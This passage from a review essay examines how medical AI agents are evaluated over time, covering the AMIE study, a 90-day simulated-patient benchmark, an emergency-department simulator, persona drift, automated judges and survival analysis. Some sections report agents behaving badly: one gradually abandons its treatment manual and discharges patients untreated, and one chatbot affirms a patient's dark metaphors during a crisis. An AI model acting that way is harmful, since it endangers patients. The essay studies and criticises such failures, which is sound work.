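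AMIE combined two agents built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. One talked to the patient and carried a summary of the case, a list of likely diagnoses and the current plan from each visit to the next. The other wrote the plan after searching 627 clinical guidelines, which the physicians could also consult. After each visit, AMIE and the physician each listed their diagnoses, tests and treatments in a questionnaire. Three specialists then rated each case without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had handled it, and the researchers used the median rating, or the majority vote for yes-or-no questions.

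| Cases rated favourably, AMIE against physicians | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95% against 72% | 96% against 80% | 98% against 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% against 66% | 90% against 62% | 94% against 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% against 62% | 95% against 65% | 95% against 67% |

All of these differences are statistically significant, and the physicians did not score significantly higher on any of the 15 measures of plan quality. The paper calls AMIE "non-inferior" to the physicians. Strictly, that term requires setting in advance how much worse an agent may be, but the paper's description of its statistical methods includes only tests for a difference.

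Specialists and patient actors also used five-point scales to rate ten features of the care, such as how well the doctor monitored and adjusted the plan. Liévin and colleagues counted a preference whenever one side scored higher. Across 51 combinations of feature, visit and type of rater, AMIE was preferred in a median of 47% of cases and the physicians in a median of 7%. A median of 49% were ties, including cases with a missing rating.

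AMIE's plans stayed good across visits, but its lead did not come from following the patient over time. Its lead on overall plans was 23 points at visit 1, when there was no earlier visit to draw on, then 16 points at visit 2 and 17 at visit 3.

Part of AMIE's lead may reflect how much each side wrote. After one first visit, the physician recommended a line of possible drug types "based on results" and a referral, while AMIE wrote four detailed paragraphs. Busy doctors often write short notes, and the specialists could judge only the written recommendations and the chat. The format was also unfamiliar to the physicians.

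The paper's referees at *Nature* doubted the comparison for other reasons. One of them, a physician, wrote in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that the doctor in one sample case jumped to a conclusion without asking enough questions and did not behave like a real doctor. The same referee found the doctor in the second sample more typical, but objected that nobody had independently validated the new scale for management reasoning. Another referee asked whether it was fair to judge physicians from Canada and India against British guidelines.

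The paper misreports one result about follow-up. It reports that follow-up recommendations at visit 2 were appropriate in 100% of AMIE's cases and 97% of the physicians', with a p-value below 0.001. But with 100 paired cases, the two sides differ in only three, and the exact version of the test used in the study gives a p-value of 0.25. A referee had already questioned a nearly identical figure in an earlier draft. The main results do not depend on this one, since they show much larger gaps.

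Liévin and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The scenarios had definitive answers and required little searching through old records, and new developments between visits mostly concerned the main complaint. The short gaps between visits probably helped the physicians, who had less time to forget the patient. There was no ordering software or pharmacist to catch a wrong dose, which matters because AMIE answered only 57.9% of the harder questions correctly in a separate test on medicines, even though it could search drug references. The physicians scored 47.8%. Liévin and colleagues conclude that AMIE is not ready for clinical use. The clinic study that tested it with real patients covered only single visits.

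### Whether the first plan affected the later visits

Each scenario specified in advance the changes in the patient's symptoms, her response to treatment and her test results for the later visits. *Detailed view of two sample scenarios* (2026), a supplement to the study, includes the scenario for a 53-year-old accountant with rheumatoid arthritis and pain in her fingers and feet. At visit 2 her pain has risen from 6 to 8 out of 10, and ibuprofen is not helping much. By visit 3 she is taking methotrexate and prednisone, and the pain is back to 6.

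The script also covers a first visit that "did not go as planned". If the doctor ordered no blood tests or X-rays, the patient may have gone to an emergency department out of worry and had them done there, so she has results to discuss at visit 2 either way. At that visit she is also scripted to say that she has been keeping a pain diary "as you suggested", although neither AMIE nor the physician suggested one.

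So a mistake at visit 1 could lower the rating for that visit without making the patient any worse at visit 2. The mistake could even become easier to correct. At visit 3, a doctor who had missed the arthritis would find the patient already taking methotrexate, which strongly hints at the diagnosis. Such hints may be one reason the physicians' plans improved from 72% to 81%.

The 98% at visit 3 is good evidence that AMIE can take in new results and update a plan, which is a large part of managing an illness over time. It is little evidence of how a patient would fare after three visits of AMIE's own decisions, because the scenario specified the treatment she had received by then. Only the relationship could really develop, since the same actor met the same doctor each time and could remember the earlier visits. The specialists' preference for AMIE on the relationship grew over the three visits.

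Because the scripts were fixed, the researchers could reuse them with other agents. The supplementary information to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports a re-run of all 100 scenarios with simulated patients and twelve versions of the agent. An automated judge found the plan acceptable in 95% of visits for an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash with a basic prompt, and in 72% for the version of AMIE that had been compared with the physicians. Gemini 2.5 Flash also simulated the patients and judged the plans, which may have biased the results in its favour. Even so, the re-run suggests that a newer general model can perform well without much of AMIE's special training and software.

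### Ninety days with 20 simulated patients

Three visits are few for a chronic illness. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a health agent, HealthJev, and tests it in daily conversations with 20 simulated patients over 90 days. Each patient has the diagnoses, medicines and laboratory values of a real person in MIMIC-IV, the hospital database also used for *MedLoCoMo*. The researchers added a job, a household, habits and a manner of speaking, such as anxious, terse or avoidant.

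Every day, the simulated patient pursues two or three goals, such as reporting a symptom or asking what to eat. On 86% of days, something in the conversation depends on information from 1 to 25 days earlier. Other goals are used to check whether the agent uses the latest value, for example when a patient asks on day 45 about a dose that changed on day 12. 40% of days include a privacy test, often a request from another person for information about the patient.

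An automated judge gives each day a single score from 0 to 1, based on six dimensions:

- recall of earlier information
- use of current values instead of outdated ones
- accuracy with numbers, including correcting values the patient misreports
- response to critical readings
- privacy in what the agent stores and discloses
- how well the agent meets the patient's needs overall.

Li and colleagues compared HealthJev with three other memory systems and an agent without memory, all using the same language model.

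| Agent | Mean daily score |
|---|---|
| HealthJev | 0.668 |
| MemoryBank | 0.634 |
| Mem0 | 0.593 |
| ReAct, without memory | 0.510 |
| Memp | 0.502 |

The agent without memory earned about three quarters of the top score and scored slightly higher than one of the memory systems. Much of the score therefore depends on things other than memory. Lifestyle advice and daily chat make up just over half of the goals, while questions about medication make up only 1.8%. The judge combines the six dimensions into one number, so the averages do not show whether an agent lost points for forgetting a food preference or for overlooking a dangerous blood pressure.

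Each agent has 1,800 scored days (20 patients × 90 days), but the scores are not independent, because one patient's days share the same illnesses, manner of speaking and memory store. If the agent fails to record an allergy on day 5, that may lower its scores on days 20, 41 and 77. A patient who says little may lower the scores on all 90 days. If each patient's 90 scores were identical, the 1,800 scores would contain no more information than 20 scores, one per patient. The effective number of observations is between 20 and 1,800, depending on how similar each patient's scores are.

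This affects how strong the evidence for HealthJev is. Li and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole patients, so the intervals are sound in this respect. Their significance tests, however, compare the agents day by day as if all 1,800 pairs were independent, and give p-values of about 0.0001 or less. Counting by patient is more cautious. HealthJev had a higher average than MemoryBank, the next best system, for 15 of the 20 patients. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This count ignores the size of each difference, but it is a better guide than the published p-values to whether the result would hold for 20 new patients.

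In this benchmark, as in the AMIE study, the agent's advice does not change the course of the illness. Li and colleagues wrote the patients' key statements in advance and froze the scripts. A simulated patient reacts to the agent during the day's conversation, and whatever the agent stored is still available the next day. But if the agent gives bad advice about a medicine on day 12, the laboratory values on day 13 do not change as a result. Li and colleagues begin by noting that personal health depends on what happens after the advice, and they acknowledge that simulation cannot fully reproduce this feedback.

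### Several patients and a clock

In an untimed test with one patient, an agent can ask ten more questions or order another scan without penalty. In *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) proposed testing agents in a simulated hospital where each decision affects what happens later. *Asclepius* uses their simulator for six-hour shifts in an emergency department. The agent is the only physician, with six nurses and four beds for twelve patients who arrive at different times.

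Time advances in steps of five minutes. A full history and examination takes ten minutes of the agent's time, and a blood test takes between 15 minutes and about two hours. Patients with a moderately serious condition have a hidden deadline of 90 to 120 minutes, and severely ill patients have one of 30 to 60 minutes. If the agent has not completed the necessary treatment by then, the patient's vital signs start to worsen. Once the agent completes the treatment, the decline stops and the patient recovers at a rate that depends on the treatment. If a severely ill patient collapses, the physician must spend another 20 to 30 minutes on them while the other patients wait.

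An automated judge scores each patient's care from 1 to 5. The baseline agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with clinical tools and a handwritten manual, scored 4.39 for diagnosis but only 2.94 for critical actions and 3.34 for timeliness. It usually made the right diagnosis, but it often left out necessary steps or took them late. It gave no disease-specific treatment to 19% of the patients it diagnosed correctly, a failure that a test of diagnosis alone would have missed.

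One patient arrived with atrial flutter, a rapid heart rhythm. The baseline agent recognised it and ordered heparin and fluids, but nothing to slow the heart. The patient's heart rate rose from 135 to 153 and the oxygen level fell from 95% to 86%. The paper's improved system, also called Asclepius, uses a separate agent to check for missing treatments. That agent noticed the omission, the system added a drug to control the heart rate, and the same patient stabilised. A fixed script would have given both systems the same vital signs an hour later, regardless of the treatment they ordered.

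Asclepius combines such helper agents with a library of treatment guides and a manual that another agent rewrites after each shift. Over all ten groups of patients, it raised the score for critical actions from 2.94 to 3.67. On the four groups not used to rewrite the manual, that score rose by 0.63, which was still statistically significant, but the gain in timeliness was not. Each system handled each group only once, so the results do not show how much a second attempt would differ.

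The paper also reports that the baseline agent followed its manual less as the shift went on. The manual tells the agent to treat patients before discharging or admitting them. In the first two hours, 16% of its patients left its care with at most one treatment order, compared with 57% in the last two hours. For Asclepius, the share rose from 10% to 12%. The paper attributes the difference to fading adherence to instructions, arguing that both systems had the same patients in the same order and therefore the same queues. But the queues could have differed, because an agent that works slowly or lets a patient collapse early on creates its own backlog. It may then rush patients out at the end of the shift, so a long queue would produce the same figures as fading adherence.

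A company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so a health app does not run out of time the way a single physician does. But appointments, nurses and scans are still limited. An agent that sends every worried user to a clinic would look cautious in a test with one patient, but in a real health system it would delay other patients' care.

### Fixed and responsive patients compared

The difference between the designs comes down to how the patient's condition changes. Let s_t be the patient's condition at visit t and a_t what the agent does there. In a fixed test, the author has written every later condition in advance:

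s_{t+1} = the condition in the script for visit t+1

In a responsive test, a rule F works it out from the present condition, the agent's action and chance events e_t:

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, e_t)

Only the second equation contains a_t, so an early error can make the next decision harder only in a responsive test.

| Does the agent's action change... | AMIE study | HealthJev benchmark | Emergency simulator |
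|---|---|---|---|
| the rest of the conversation or shift? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| what the agent has on record later? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the patient's later condition? | No | No | Yes |
| the care of other patients? | No | No | Yes |
| Period covered | Three visits, weeks or months apart in the story | 90 days | Six hours |

None of the three designs combines a responsive patient with months of care. The emergency simulator comes closest to showing the consequences of a decision, but its patients leave after a few hours and do not return. Long single tasks also lack follow-up. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 75 demanding jobs with raw clinical data, and each job ends when the agent delivers its result.

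Responsive tests depend on the rule F being right. In the emergency simulator, a language model generates the vital signs, and the patient stops declining once the agent has completed a prepared list of critical actions. A sound treatment missing from the list might not help the patient. The rule would be harder to write for chronic illness, because it would have to cover how kidneys respond to a drug over a year and whether the patient takes the drug at all. A clinician writing a fixed script only has to describe one plausible course of the illness.

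Scores are also harder to compare when patients respond to the agent's decisions. In hour five of an emergency shift, one agent may have a calm department and the other a full one, so a low score can reflect poor decisions in that hour or three hours earlier. A tester could separate the two causes by saving the simulator's state at hour four and starting both agents from it.

Even a fixed script can test whether an agent corrects its own mistakes. The tester would write an error, such as advice to stay on 2,000 milligrams of metformin, into the record of visit 1 under the agent's name, and script visit 2 to show the result. The agent would pass if it identified the cause, changed the dose and told the patient that the earlier advice had been wrong.

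## How far simulated patients and automated judges can be trusted

Long tests rely on language models to play the patients, and usually to mark the results. Actors could not hold enough conversations to test every new version of a model. Li and colleagues needed 9,000 simulated days of conversation to compare five agents on the HealthJev benchmark, and even the AMIE study, with three visits per scenario, took its actors 600 visits. If a 90-day conversation ran in real time, the company might also replace the model before the test ended.

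*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), a study of psychiatric interviews, describes a simulated patient as part of the measuring instrument. The patient's replies determine what the agent can find out and how much effort that takes, so a fault in the simulation can be mistaken for a strength or weakness of the agent.

### How researchers build a simulated patient

A simulated version of the invented woman with diabetes would start with a profile of her age, illnesses, medicines and manner of speaking. The profile would also contain hidden facts, such as her penicillin allergy, and rules for when she discloses them. She might mention the hives once in session 3, and after that only if the agent asks about allergies. The software would carry her state from one session to the next, so that her metformin dose stays at 1,000 milligrams from session 12 onwards.

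The disclosure rules matter most for a test of memory. If the simulated patient volunteered her allergy in session 30, an agent with no memory would pass. This kind of oversharing is one of the most common faults of simulated patients, according to *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026).

Designers restrict what simulated patients can say in several ways. In *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing with 345 simulated patients, the software produces each reply in two stages. If the first stage finds nothing in the patient's profile that answers the question, the patient may only express uncertainty or say that the symptom is absent. Li and colleagues gave the model playing the patient only the day's goals and the statements it was allowed to make, so it had little else to reveal. The simulator in *ResidencyRL*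 (2026) checks each draft reply for eleven possible faults, including too much cooperation and knowledge that a patient would not have.

Gaps in the profile cause a different problem, because the model fills them with invented details. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), one simulated patient whose profile did not mention past psychotherapy described having had it in one interview and denied it in two others. An agent that remembered the first answer would seem to have made a mistake.

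A simulated patient's attitude also has to develop plausibly. *PatientAct* (2026) reports that simply putting the profile in the prompt produces therapy clients who disclose readily and resolve their problems within one session, which leaves little for a second session to test. Telling the model to be resistant instead produces a client who resists in the same way whether the therapist is kind or dismissive.

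### Persona drift

In *persona drift*, a simulated person gradually departs from the assigned character, often towards the agreeable, coherent manner that language models have by default. Suppose a simulated patient argues with the agent in session 1 and accepts its advice in session 4. The agent may have earned her trust, or the model playing her may have drifted from its sceptical character. A tester cannot tell which happened from the agent's scores.

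*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in simulated students with ADHD, not patients in treatment. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) each played a student with frequent or occasional symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek played the friend, with the same instructions throughout. After every four messages, four automated judges rated the latest stretch of the conversation on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire, scored from 0 to 54 in total.

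The experiment comprised 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. One group received no correction, and the others received one of five.

| Correction | Score after message 4 | Score after message 28 | Cut in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when the score had drifted | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
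| Full profile repeated, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full profile repeated, when the score had drifted | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction written for the observed drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without correction, most visible symptoms had disappeared by the end of a single chat. In the most effective correction, another model compared the latest ratings with those after message 4 and wrote a few sentences on which behaviours the student should show more or less. This cut the rate of decline after message 8 by 87%, from 2.39 to 0.32 points per four messages.

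The benefit over the whole conversation was smaller. With correction, the score fell by 7.7 points instead of 19.9, about 61% less. Most of the remaining fall seems to have happened before the first correction could take effect, so testers would do better to start correcting earlier.

The best correction also had an advantage in the scoring, because the same questionnaire guided it and measured its success. The model may have learned to display the listed symptoms without becoming a more convincing student. The four models that played the students also served as the judges, and the study included no real students for comparison. Leins and colleagues warn that a stable character is not necessarily a valid one. The corrections were meant to preserve the model's behavior as it stood after message 4, even if that behavior was already a caricature.

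Dongre and colleagues found that drift levelled off within about ten turns, but in the school conversation it continued to the end. This may be because their simulated customers had a goal that the shop's replies kept bringing up, while nothing later reminded the student of the assigned symptoms. A simulated patient chatting about daily life over many weeks may be more like the student than the customers. Starting each session with the full profile might reset the drift, but notes the character wrote after drifting could carry the drift into later sessions.

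### Four sessions of simulated therapy

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the simulated patient's condition changes over several weeks in response to the agent. The 15 patients all have alcohol use disorder and cover every combination of five types of the disorder, taken from a large American survey, and three levels of readiness to change.

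Gemini 2.5 Pro plays each patient and keeps ten ratings from 1 to 5, including hopelessness, craving and belief in one's ability to abstain. At every turn, it interprets the agent's message based on the patient's beliefs, updates the ratings, gives a reason for the change, picks a way of coping and then writes the reply. After the session, a model writes a journal entry for the following week and judges whether the patient suffered any of ten kinds of harm, such as relapse, dropping out or suicide. The next session starts from the updated ratings.

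Each agent gave 30 courses of treatment of up to four weekly sessions. Two of the agents followed a prompt for motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. In another condition, patients read an official booklet about drinking instead of talking to an agent. One agent was deliberately harmful, and all 30 of its patients quit after one session.

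| Condition | Adverse outcomes | Severe psychological crises | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, minimal prompt | 217 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini, therapy prompt | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, therapy prompt | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The therapy prompt significantly increased the total number of adverse outcomes with ChatGPT. Patients' recovery scores improved over the sessions only with the minimally prompted ChatGPT and with Gemini. During crises, the Character.AI agent tended to join in with a patient's dark metaphors instead of questioning them. When one patient described their mind as a machine that produced pain, the agent called this an excellent metaphor and extended it.

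The absolute rates are too high to be believable as forecasts. Thirteen of the 150 simulated patients in the table (nearly 9%) died by suicide within about a month. Real people with alcohol use disorder have a raised risk of suicide, but it is far lower than that. The simulated patients also averaged nearly five adverse outcomes per simulated week. The prompt gives the model a list of harms to choose from, which probably encourages it to choose several.

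Comparisons between agents could still be sound if the simulation exaggerated harm equally for all of them. But the booklet's result gives reason to doubt this, because it is odd that a standard education booklet led to more than twice as many adverse outcomes as a chatbot. A group of simulated patients who received no intervention would have shown how many adverse outcomes the simulator produces on its own.

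Steenstra and colleagues argue that a dangerous reply counts against an agent even if the simulated patient who prompted it was not fully realistic. This is a good reason to take the transcripts seriously, because they show what the agent can say. But it does not establish how often the agent would say it to real people, or that an agent that passes the test is safe for them.

The evidence that the patients are realistic is mixed. Simulated patients filled in standard questionnaires, and their answers closely matched their assigned traits, with a correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness. However, the prompt included each patient's hopelessness rating, so the match mainly shows that the model can translate a profile into questionnaire answers. Nine clinicians and graduate students rated the patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5, but they read only first sessions.

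The ratings therefore cannot show whether the patients had drifted by session 4. Steenstra and colleagues warn that in longer simulations a patient may drift towards the underlying model's usual, agreeable behaviour. They suggest separating traits by how fast each can plausibly change. Readiness to stop drinking may well grow over a few weeks of therapy, but the aggression of someone with antisocial personality disorder should not fade just because the conversation is long.

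### What ordinary prompting fails to reproduce

Patients with dementia or milder cognitive impairment are especially hard to simulate, because the model has to speak less coherently than it normally does. Two people with the same diagnosis may also have different difficulties, such as poor memory in one and poor attention in the other. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Prompt* that written instructions are too imprecise to control which ability is impaired and how badly.

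Their alternative changes the model's internal calculations. They compare its internal states for impaired and healthy versions of the same conversation, average the differences, and obtain a *steering vector* v for each type of impairment. While the model writes a reply, the software adds this vector to the internal state h at some of the tokens:

h′ₜ = hₜ + zₜ · v, where zₜ is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise

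Lapses are occasional when s is low and constant when it is high. In principle, a tester could raise s from session to session to simulate a patient whose memory is failing, but s does not correspond to a score on a clinical memory test.

Human raters gave the steered patients, played by the small model Qwen3-8B, an average of 3.96 for authenticity. GPT-5 scored 3.32 with a direct prompt and 3.83 with a more elaborate prompting method, so better prompting closed most of the gap. Zhang and colleagues report a clearer advantage for steering in controlling severity, about 19% over the best alternative. However, they derived the steering vectors from impaired speech written by a language model, and each conversation lasted only ten turns. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) reports more favorable evidence for prompting. Two senior physicians checked 32 of its simulated consultations and found that patients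 with poor recall or disorientation generally behaved as instructed.

Clinicians' impressions are an uncertain standard, though. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared replies from two versions of a patient simulator in 41 dialogues. In 46% of cases they preferred the version that gave less specific detail, and in 24% they preferred the original. But they agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict (0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect), although agreement was better where they felt competent to judge. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, adds that clinicians may compare a simulated chat with the therapy sessions they know, although people address chatbots much more directly.

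### Simulated and real users on the same task

A convincing reply is weak evidence that a simulated patient acts like a real one. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, found that people identified simulated patients' replies less often than they would have by guessing. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) found that simulated patients conveyed much the same clinical content as human actors, but with more negative emotion. Neither result shows whether an agent would do equally well with simulated patients and with humans.

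In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of everyday medical situations. They asked them to name relevant conditions and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the participants.

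| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real users with the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group named conditions more accurately than the chatbot users and chose the right level of care about as often. The simulation showed some of the loss on conditions but none of the loss on care. Simulated users were also far too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none.

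The simulation also did little to predict which scenarios people would find difficult. Real and simulated users' scores were weakly related for choosing care and showed no relationship for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, so a modest relationship could exist.

The transcripts help explain why people did worse. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of all conversations, but the participants often left it out of their final answer. A test that scores only the agent's messages would miss this last omission.

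The study took place in 2024, so its percentages do not describe current chatbots. Its simulated users had a simple prompt without the disclosure controls described above, and its real users were imagining symptoms, not experiencing them. Later work outside medicine supports the general finding. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably than the people did.

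Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated shoppers overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Replacing the model that played the shopper changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English.

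Newer medical tests, which used written cases, have found further problems. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health failed to send the patient to an emergency department in more than half of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) notes that this figure comes from 33 of 64 answers, all about variants of four cases. It retests the cases as ordinary patient messages and concludes that the test's format accounts for part of the measured failure.

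### Automated judges

Agreement between automated judges and people depends on what they are judging. *Ask or Answer* (2026), a paper on conversations about health misinformation, found that a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the human consensus on whether advice was tailored and practical, but only 0.50 on whether it suited the audience. The judge's average scores were 0.07 to 0.14 points higher than the human averages on a five-point scale, so a judge can be close to people on average and still disagree with them considerably about individual conversations.

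Automated judges may also be too willing to give a rating. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, clinicians marked half of the rating fields as unclear or not addressed, and a language model marked far fewer that way. The clinicians and the model had conducted separate interviews, so part of the difference may come from what each asked. But a judge that guesses when the transcript lacks the information would also tend to give an agent credit for questions it never asked.

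Even when several automated judges agree, they still need to be checked against people. The four judges in the ADHD study agreed almost perfectly (0.97 for their average), but similar models can make the same mistake.

Long transcripts add further risks because the judge, like the agent, has to find and connect distant passages. Even the best models omit much of what matters in long medical records, so a judge could easily overlook a contradiction between sessions 3 and 30. Judging short excerpts avoids this but hides slow patterns, such as reassurance repeated over many turns. One compromise is to give the judge the excerpt and a dated list of facts the agent should have known. Testers can also measure the effect of length by placing the same faulty reply early, in the middle and late in otherwise identical transcripts.

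Small errors add up when a judge checks every message. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently of one another, a session with 48 harmless replies has a 38% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁸) of at least one false alarm. Steenstra and colleagues validated their crisis detector on 40 statements, and it classified 93% of them correctly. That sample is too small to establish a false alarm rate as low as 1%, because even a judge that made no errors on 40 harmless statements could have a rate of about 7%.

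Rule-based scoring avoids many of these problems when the correct answer is a name, a number or a recorded action, as in AgingBench. Software can check whether an agent stated the current metformin dose or ordered a particular blood test. It can also handle some free text. Bean and colleagues used software to match participants' answers to a list of conditions, allowing for misspellings, and compared the results with 200 answers they had scored by hand. About 96% of the matches were correct, and the software accepted about 96% of the answers it should have.

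Rules cannot easily determine whether an explanation was clear or a warning urgent enough. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests agents that explain hospital discharge instructions. Its judge answers 21 yes-or-no questions about whether the conversation covered a topic correctly, using only the patient's discharge note. Answering them still requires a language model, but physicians can check the answers more easily than an overall score.

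### Checks before believing a simulation

- Run each simulated patient for the full number of sessions with a scripted agent whose replies stay equally good. Any trend in how much the patient discloses or agrees is then drift, and a similar trend with a real agent is no evidence of improvement.
- Count how often the patient reveals a hidden fact too early or contradicts the profile. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) audits such faults and reports them separately from the agent's score.
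- Include a seriously faulty agent and a group of patients who receive no help. The faulty agent should do clearly worse, and relapses, dropouts and deaths in the untreated group should be roughly as common as in real patients.
- Use a second model to play the patients. If the ranking of the agents changes, it depends on the simulator.
- Report discarded sessions by type of patient. In *DischargeBench*, sessions with distrustful patients were nearly eight times as likely as those with neutral ones to end because the simulated patient broke character. Leaving them out would make the remaining patients easier to deal with.
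- Ask clinicians to score a random sample of late sessions, including some that the judge passed, without seeing its verdicts.
- Repeat part of the test with real people, and compare the spread of results and the order of difficulty as well as the averages. Without this comparison, a simulation can reveal ways in which an agent fails but cannot estimate how often it would fail with patients.

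## Measuring reliability as a function of time

If an agent is right in 98% of sessions and its errors are independent, it gets through 50 sessions without an error only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A patient who talks to a health agent once a week reaches 50 sessions in about a year.

The average can also hide differences in risk between patients. Suppose half of them have simple histories and no risk of error, while the other half have a 4% risk in every session. The failure rate in the first session is still 2%, and 50 sessions still produce an average of one error per patient. But 56% of patients now have no errors, while those in the high-risk half average two each, and only 13% of them have none. The developer would then gain more from finding out what the high-risk patients have in common than from improving the agent generally, which is what it would have to do if everyone faced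 the same risk.

### Survival curves and hazards

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death or the breakdown of a machine. For an agent, the event is usually the first failure, and testers measure time in turns or sessions. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, define two quantities for conversations:

- The *survival curve*, S(t), is the probability of no failure up to and including turn t.
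- The *hazard*, h(t), is the chance of a first failure at turn t, given no failure before it.

Multiplying the chances of getting through each turn gives the survival curve:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The score C_T in the stick-or-switch experiment is a survival curve of this kind.

Some conversations end before the agent fails, so nobody knows when it would have failed. Statisticians call these cases *censored*. The Kaplan–Meier method counts each one until it ends. At each session, it divides the number of first failures by the number of patients still present with no earlier failure. In this invented example, 100 patients start and 41 leave early.

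| Session | Patients still at risk | First failures | Estimated hazard | Estimated survival | Leave afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 95% | 15 |
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 5% | 90% | 26 |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 81% | – |

Counting every patient who left as a success would put survival at 86%, and excluding them would put it at 76%. The estimate of 81% is correct only if the patients who left faced the same risk as those who stayed.

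The choice of event matters as much as the method. A curve of time to the first error of any kind counts a wrong clinic address the same as a dangerous dose, so a clinical test needs a separate curve for serious errors. A first-error curve also omits everything after that error, including whether the agent corrected itself.

### What the shape of the hazard suggests

| Hazard | Possible explanation | What follows for the developer |
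|---|---|---|
| Rising | Something builds up, such as contradictory records or irrelevant text | Cleaning up the records or starting a new chat may help |
| Flat | Every session carries the same risk, whatever came before | A fresh start will not help, so the agent has to improve at single sessions |
| Falling | The agent gets to know the patient, or the patients at highest risk have already had their first failure | Separate these explanations before crediting the agent |

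The second explanation for a falling hazard is that patients differ in risk. In the example with two halves, the hazard for all patients together falls from 2% in session 1 to about 0.5% in session 50, although no patient's risk has changed. By then, most of the patients without a failure were never at risk. Statisticians call such hidden differences in risk *frailty*.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) argued that a constant hazard explained data on software tasks from the research organisation METR well. Under that model, every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Later analyses found that a falling hazard fitted better, and Ord changed his view in 2026.

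*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success against task length cannot show how the hazard changes within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curve as a hazard that falls within every task. Even a hazard that rises within each task can produce it. Ord raised the possibility of a mixture of tasks with constant hazards in a footnote to his original paper.

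Repeating the same tasks helps to tell the explanations apart. In the example with two halves, suppose a tester runs each patient's 50 sessions twice. 51% of patients would get through both times, because the same risk-free patients succeed in both runs. If all patients had the same 56% chance of getting through, only about 32% would do so. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data with a similar pattern. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

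### Survival analysis applied to agents

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, September 2026) reports 84,540 runs of a test based on the Stanford marshmallow experiment. At each of 20 steps, the agent could eat one marshmallow and end the run, or wait. If it waited to the end, it received two. Eating early counted as failure.

The experiments used eight models, all either small or older than today's leading ones, across 64 combinations of conditions. The agent was either alone or able to see what others chose. It played a child, an adult, a senior or nobody in particular, and had one of four levels of appetite for marshmallows. It was either required to question itself before deciding or given the option to.

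The agents ate early in 14,025 runs, or 16.6%. (The paper gives 17.6%, an average over the combinations of model and condition.) About 6% ate at the very first opportunity, and the risk was much lower afterwards. The hazard took three shapes:

- For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, it stayed low and nearly flat.
- For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it was concentrated in the first few steps.
- For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it was high at the start and rose again from about step 14.

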